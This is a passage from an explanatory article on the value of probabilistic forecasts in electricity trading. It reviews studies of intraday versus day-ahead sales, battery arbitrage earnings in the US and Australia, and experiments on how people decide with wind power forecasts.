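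$$\pi(q) = q\,\hat y\,(P_{\mathrm{DA}} - P_{\mathrm{ID}}) + Y\,(P_{\mathrm{ID}} - c)$$

Only the first term depends on *q*, and the company already knows ŷ. To maximise expected profit, it should therefore sell everything day-ahead if it expects the day-ahead price to be higher, and nothing day-ahead if it expects the intraday price to be higher. The profit-maximising strategy in the study chose only these two extremes, and left everything for the intraday market in 51.3% of cases.

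This strategy earned 4.07% more profit than always selling day-ahead from July 2019 to June 2021, and 4.26% more over the next two years. In the first period, always selling intraday would have earned 3.04% more than always selling day-ahead, so the forecasts added only about 1% to the profit of the better fixed strategy. In the second period, always selling day-ahead was the better fixed strategy, so the forecasts added the full 4.26%. Since the choice of *q* depends only on the expected price difference, a good point forecast of that difference might have earned as much, but the study does not include that comparison.

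A company that worries about bad outcomes needs the joint forecast to choose how much of its output to sell in each market. High wind output tends to lower prices in both, and the company can reduce its exposure by splitting its sales between them. When Maciejowska and Nitka maximised the average profit over the worst 10% of outcomes, splitting sales was the best choice in more than 70% of cases. Profit was still 2.10% and 2.79% higher than with day-ahead sales alone, and the average result in the worst 10% of hours was also better.

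A company deciding whether to produce at all needs a joint forecast even if it is not risk-averse, because the last term multiplies output by price. Suppose output is equally likely to be 10 or 30 megawatt-hours, the intraday price is 30 euros per megawatt-hour when output is low and zero when it is high, and the operating cost is 10 euros per megawatt-hour. A company that sells only intraday gains 200 euros when output is low and loses 300 when it is high, an average loss of 50. Multiplying the average output of 20 by the average margin of 5 would wrongly predict a profit of 100 euros.

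Maciejowska and Nitka let the company shut down for an hour if the probability of a loss reached a limit. In the first period, a limit of about 30% worked best. The company stopped production in the riskiest 5–6% of hours, which raised its profit to as much as 10% above the profit from day-ahead sales alone. In the second period, when prices were much higher, the best limit was about 70%, and very low limits led to less profit than day-ahead sales alone. A company that had tuned its limit on the first period would probably have shut down too often in the second. This is a good reason to be careful with the battery results from Germany and Spain, where the researchers used the same form of limit and also chose it after seeing the profits.

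In a Swedish study of hybrid plants, which combine renewable generation with a battery, whether probabilistic forecasts were worth using depended on the size of the battery. A larger battery can make them less valuable by absorbing forecast errors. In the earlier wind example, with a surplus cost of 10 euros and a shortfall cost of 40, selling the best quantile instead of the mean saved 225 euros an hour. If a battery could absorb up to 25 megawatt-hours of surplus or shortfall for free, the saving would fall to about 56 euros, and with 50 megawatt-hours it would be zero. But a larger battery can also make the forecasts more valuable, since it gives the owner more trades to plan.

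### Choosing the moment to sell

In continuous intraday trading, a seller must choose when to trade. *Probabilistic intraday electricity price forecasting using generative machine learning* tests this choice on 200 days in Germany in 2019. The seller has one megawatt-hour for each delivery hour and can sell it in any of ten periods from three hours to 30 minutes before delivery.

On a scale where 0 means always selling at the worst time and 100 means always selling at the best, selling based on the generative model's price paths scored about 52.3. A linear regression with past errors scored 51.8, and always selling in the last period, which needs no forecast, scored 50.3. The paper's reported 4% gain over selling in the last period is relative to the score of 50.3, not to the seller's revenue. The regression had the better energy score, so ranking the two models by energy score and by profit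 again gave opposite orders, though the differences were small.

The selling rule, which picks the period with the highest price on the most paths, may have wasted some of the information in the paths. Suppose the price is always 50 euros in one period, and in another it is 51 with probability 0.6 and 30 otherwise. A seller following the rule would choose the second period and earn 42.60 euros on average, instead of 50. A risk-neutral seller who fixes the time in advance would again need only expected prices.

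A joint forecast becomes more useful if the seller can change the plan as prices arrive, because it can show what an early rise implies for later prices. *Scenario generation of intraday electricity price paths for optimal trading* (Puć and Janczura, 2026) simulates a trader who reconsiders the plan every five minutes. The trader gives more weight to the simulated paths that have been closest to the actual price so far and recalculates the forecast for the remaining time. The trader changes the plan only if the predicted improvement exceeds a threshold, which is higher when recent errors have been large. Puć and Janczura chose the settings on data from the second half of 2019 and tested them on 2020, which avoids the hindsight problem of the battery study.

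They report that the simulated paths beat simple benchmarks with most trading strategies, and that updating the weights raised profits further with little effect on the risk of losses. Again, the forecasts ranked differently by CRPS. A benchmark that adds randomly chosen past price movements to the latest price had the best CRPS. Paths based on errors in demand, wind and solar forecasts had the most accurate medians, but they were too similar to each other, and their CRPS was about 15% worse than the benchmark's.

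Puć and Janczura leave out transaction costs and assume that the trades do not move the price. One of their simulated traders buys and sells for every quarter-hour, making 192 trades a day, so even a small cost per trade could use up much of its gain.

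## Evidence from operating plants and from people using forecasts

Few studies compare battery owners' actual earnings with the profit they could have made with perfect foresight, and even fewer isolate the effect of forecasts. In the most detailed recent comparison, batteries at American solar plants added less than 40% of the value they could have added with perfect foresight, but much of the shortfall had little to do with forecasting energy prices. Experiments on how people use probabilistic forecasts are also rare, and the best-known one had a flawed design.

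### Solar plants with batteries in the United States

*Identifying Barriers to Solar and Storage Hybrids* (Seel, Mulvaney Kemp and colleagues, 2026) compared the actual operation of 49 plants with the best possible operation. Its benchmark is a price taker with perfect foresight who counts $10 of wear for each megawatt-hour that goes into or out of the battery. In 2024 the plants' output was worth $39 per megawatt-hour of solar generation, 62% of the possible $63. The batteries added $14 of a possible $36, or 38%. The 38% is a better measure of how well owners ran their batteries, because the solar panels produce much of the plants' value by themselves.

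The value comes from selling energy, from capacity payments for being available when power is scarce, and from reserves. The table gives the actual and the best possible value in 2024, in dollars per megawatt-hour of solar generation:

| Region | Energy | Capacity | Reserves | Share of the battery's possible added value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 27 / 32 | 25 / 57 | 1 / 13 | 37% |
| New England | 38 / 38 | 12 / 14 | 3 / 33 | 36% |
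| New York | 38 / 37 | 20 / 19 | 0 / 11 | 44% |
| Texas | 24 / 26 | – | 3 / 8 | 44% |
| Western utility 1 | 22 / 33 | 11 / 28 | – | 40% |
| Western utility 2 | 20 / 28 | 13 / 17 | – | 46% |

In New England and New York, almost all of the gap is in reserves. The New York plants are small, and the rules that would let them sell reserves were still being written. Many of the New England plants earn most of their money from state programmes. A better price forecast would not have changed either situation. In California, the largest gap is in capacity payments, partly because the benchmark uses high capacity prices that the plants may not have been able to get.

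The energy column also reflects more than forecasting losses, because the best plan sometimes gives up energy revenue to earn more from reserves. This may be why the New York plants earned slightly more from energy than the benchmark did.

The two western utilities had the largest gaps in energy value. Seel and colleagues suggest that the second utility missed the morning price peak because it relied on internal schedules and rules of thumb. The theorem that better information cannot lower expected profit assumes that users choose the best action given their forecast. Even a perfect forecast has no value to an operator who always charges at midday and discharges in the evening.

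The clearest example of a forecasting loss comes from a battery plant in Texas. On 9 September 2023, during record heat, the price at the plant spiked in the afternoon and again in the evening. The battery discharged only in the evening spike, although with perfect foresight it could have discharged at full power in both. But an owner who knew the true probabilities might also have saved the energy for the evening.

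Seel and colleagues list imperfect price forecasts among the causes of the overall gap, but do not estimate how much they contribute to it. Other causes include contracts that require fixed deliveries and owners who keep producing at negative prices to meet volume targets. Some of the data are also unreliable. At a plant in Arkansas, the battery appears to have reduced the plant's value by $1 per megawatt-hour, possibly because the researchers had to estimate the plant's solar output.

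### California's early batteries

A simple comparison with perfect foresight can be misleading. Lamp and Samano (2022), in *Large-scale battery storage, short-term market outcomes, and arbitrage*, used data on California's whole battery fleet from June 2018 to March 2020. With perfect foresight, a typical battery would have earned about $34,800 a year for each megawatt-hour of capacity from energy trading. The fleet's actual pattern of charging and discharging would have lost about $6,200.

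Owners could have avoided a loss by leaving their batteries idle, so bad forecasts are unlikely to explain one. Many owners were probably also earning money from grid services. Batteries with 44% of the fleet's capacity were registered for reserves or frequency regulation, which means charging and discharging to keep the grid's frequency stable. Lamp and Samano counted the energy these batteries bought and sold, but had no data on payments for these services. They also had only fleet totals, so they could not exclude these batteries from the comparison.

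The fleet also returned only 66% of the electricity it took in, so the selling price had to be about 50% above the buying price for a trade to break even.

### Australia's published price forecasts

Australia offers a better test of forecasts because the market operator publishes its own. It updates its forecasts for the next hour every five minutes, and a second set, which runs to the end of the next trading day, every half-hour. Both sets give a single price for each period, with no indication of uncertainty, as *Uncertainty Discounting in Deterministic Black Box Price Predictions for Energy Arbitrage* (2025) points out.

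These forecasts are unusual because they are also meant to influence the market. Prakash, in *Balance of Power*, explains that the operator calculates them from the offers companies have submitted so far, and companies can change the quantities they offer until seconds before delivery. Suppose the forecast for 6 p.m. is 5,000 Australian dollars per megawatt-hour, so battery owners save their energy for that hour and the price turns out to be 200. The forecast was wrong by 4,800 dollars, but it brought in the extra supply that was needed. As in the example of Ada and Ben, each owner's profit depends on what the others do with the same forecast. Prakash found that large errors have become more common since 2018 and suspects that late changes to offers are partly responsible.

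A few very large errors dominate the average forecast error. *A probabilistic forecast methodology for volatile electricity prices* (2023) reports that in 2021 the forecasts issued at midnight had a mean absolute error of about 224 dollars and a median of 18. Those few large errors can be expensive. In a simulation in *An Open-Source Energy Arbitrage Model Involving Price Bands for Risk Hedging*, imperfect forecasts cut revenue by up to half, even though 95% of them were close to the actual price.

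Prakash, Bruce and MacGill simulated batteries that could discharge for between 15 minutes and four hours, and scheduled them using the forecasts the operator published at the time. The batteries earned between 6% and about 50% less from energy trading than they would have with perfect foresight. (A later paper cites the same team for losses of 20% to 64%, with the largest losses for batteries with the shortest discharge times.) The simulated batteries had no contracts and sold no reserves, so neither affected this loss. The result applies to an owner who relies entirely on the operator's forecasts, and real owners may have better ones.

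The later paper, *Risk-aware battery arbitrage optimisation using Quantile-Based Price Forecast Error Adjustment* (Imannezhad, Soederberg and colleagues, 2026), also tests whether information about uncertainty helps. It simulates a battery on 12 days in 2025, with the schedule fixed at midnight. Using the published forecasts unadjusted, the battery earned about 55% of the 1.41 million dollars it would have earned with perfect foresight.

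They then adjusted the forecasts using the errors of the previous four weeks. For each half-hour, the battery's owner assumed a higher price than forecast when charging and a lower one when discharging, with margins based on the worst 5% of past errors. The owner also kept some energy in reserve for unexpected price spikes. These changes raised the result to 60–61%.

The gain of about 10% is encouraging, but 12 days are very few for a market in which rare price spikes matter so much. Four weeks contain only 28 forecast errors for each half-hour, so the worst 5% consists of one or two days. Part of the gain also came from the energy reserve, which the owner could release after seeing the actual price. This benefit of recourse does not require a probabilistic forecast.

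Some evidence from real operators suggests that forecasts matter. The University of Queensland trades in the Australian market with a 1.1-megawatt battery. It said that earning more from trading would depend on better forecasts from the market operator, according to pv magazine's *University of Queensland's Tesla battery paying for itself* (2020). Allcott and Chen studied the bids of every large battery in Texas from 2018 to 2024 and found that recent prices were important for forecasting. In their model, profits fall substantially when owners must submit bids earlier, with older information.

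### Battery limits and price impact

A battery can earn much less than planned for purely physical reasons. *Unlocking Extra Value from Grid Batteries Using Advanced Models* (2020) describes a year-long experiment with very small batteries. The first was run using a simple model that maximised revenue. The model predicted earnings of 19.4 cents, but the battery earned 11.7 because it reached its voltage limits sooner than the model assumed. It also lost 14.4% of its capacity. The second was run using a more realistic model that also accounted for wear. That model predicted 11.5 cents, and the battery earned 11.0 and lost only 1.7% of its capacity. Someone comparing only the first battery's planned and actual earnings might have blamed the 40% shortfall on bad price forecasts.

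Another problem for these comparisons is that a whole fleet of batteries moves the price, even though one battery may be too small to do so. Butters, Dorsey and Gowrisankaran (2023), in *Soaking Up the Sun*, estimated that the first 5,000 megawatt-hours of storage in California would lower wholesale prices by 5.7%. Lamp and Samano found that the gap between the day's highest and lowest prices narrowed in the weeks after new batteries started operating.

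A benchmark based on actual prices is reasonable for one small battery, but it overstates what all batteries could have earned together, because perfect trading by every owner would have narrowed the price gaps they were exploiting. The effect could be stronger in reserve markets, which are often small. Seel and colleagues say that the possible gains in New England would probably shrink if many more batteries sold reserves.

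It is hard to tell from bids whether owners are trying to influence the price. An owner who offers power only at a very high price may be trying to push the price up or saving energy in case of a price spike. Yinjun-Wang and Udell (2026), in *Battery Bidding under Price Uncertainty in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, model a price taker who cares about both expected profit and CVaR, and argue that such caution can look like strategic withholding.

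### The wind-power games

Plant data rarely show what forecast the operator saw, but in an experiment, researchers can control it. The International Energy Agency's wind programme did this with an online game in 2020, which Möhrlen, Giebel and colleagues (2022), in *How do Humans decide under Wind Power Forecast Uncertainty*, describe. The 120 players sold the output of an offshore wind farm in 12 situations based on real forecasts. In very strong winds, the turbines shut down to protect themselves. For each situation, the players chose whether to sell all of the farm's output or half of it:

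| Choice | Shutdown | No shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Sell 100% | −5,000 | 5,000 |
| Sell 50% | 0 | 2,500 |

If *p* is the probability of a shutdown, selling everything has the higher expected profit when

$$5000(1-p) - 5000p > 2500(1-p)$$

which means that *p* is below one third. The best decision therefore depends on a probability, and a single forecast of wind speed does not provide one.

The players first made each decision using three single-valued forecasts of wind speed and power. They then saw a probabilistic forecast and could keep or change their decision. According to a summary from ESIG, an American industry group, the probabilistic forecasts led to slightly higher income, more correct decisions and fewer risky ones. Players changed their decision in 18% of cases, or about two of the 12 cases each, and 91% of players changed at least one decision.

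Making fewer risky decisions is not always better. If the probability of a shutdown is 20%, selling everything earns 3,000 on average, while selling half earns 2,000. A player who becomes more cautious whenever a forecast shows some uncertainty would earn less on average in such cases. In one situation where the forecast showed little uncertainty, players made the opposite mistake and sold everything.

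A more serious problem is that everyone saw the probabilistic forecast second, so some of the improvement may have come from deciding a second time. But people often stick to a decision they have already made, which would hide some of the forecast's benefit. Möhrlen and colleagues recognised that this design could not show how well people decide with probabilistic forecasts alone.

They designed a second game to fix this. Each player makes one set of decisions with single-valued forecasts and another with probabilistic ones, in random order, and states how confident they are in each decision. This makes it possible to compare the two kinds of forecast directly and to see whether more confident players also make better decisions.

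Neither game involves real losses. The players of the first game were anonymous and the organisers stored no information about them (IEA Wind, 2021), so nobody knows how many were professional traders. The designers assumed that about 5% of the time accounts for 95% of the cost of forecast errors, and they built the game around these difficult events. Any benefit in these cases would therefore be much smaller when averaged over a whole year.

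### Forecasting competitions and everyday practice

The 2024 Hybrid Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition comes closer to real work. Teams submitted forecasts and bids for British wind and solar farms every day for three months, before anyone knew the outcome, so they could not choose a trading rule in hindsight. The competition had separate prizes for the best pinball loss and the highest revenue. *The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024* (2025) reports that revenue depended on the trading strategy as well as the forecasts. Because the teams had chosen to enter a forecasting contest, they probably used their forecasts better than most companies would.

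There seems to be no good survey of how many power companies use probabilistic forecasts, or what they use them for. People who work with the industry describe slow adoption. IEA Wind (2024) lists scepticism, misinterpretation and reluctance as barriers. Möhrlen and colleagues add that companies' energy management software is a technical barrier because it accepts only a single value for each forecast.

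A company with such software may still be able to use a probabilistic forecast. In the earlier newsvendor example, the best amount for the wind producer to sell was a single quantile, which it could enter as an ordinary number. The software is a bigger obstacle when the decision depends on how several hours or markets move together.
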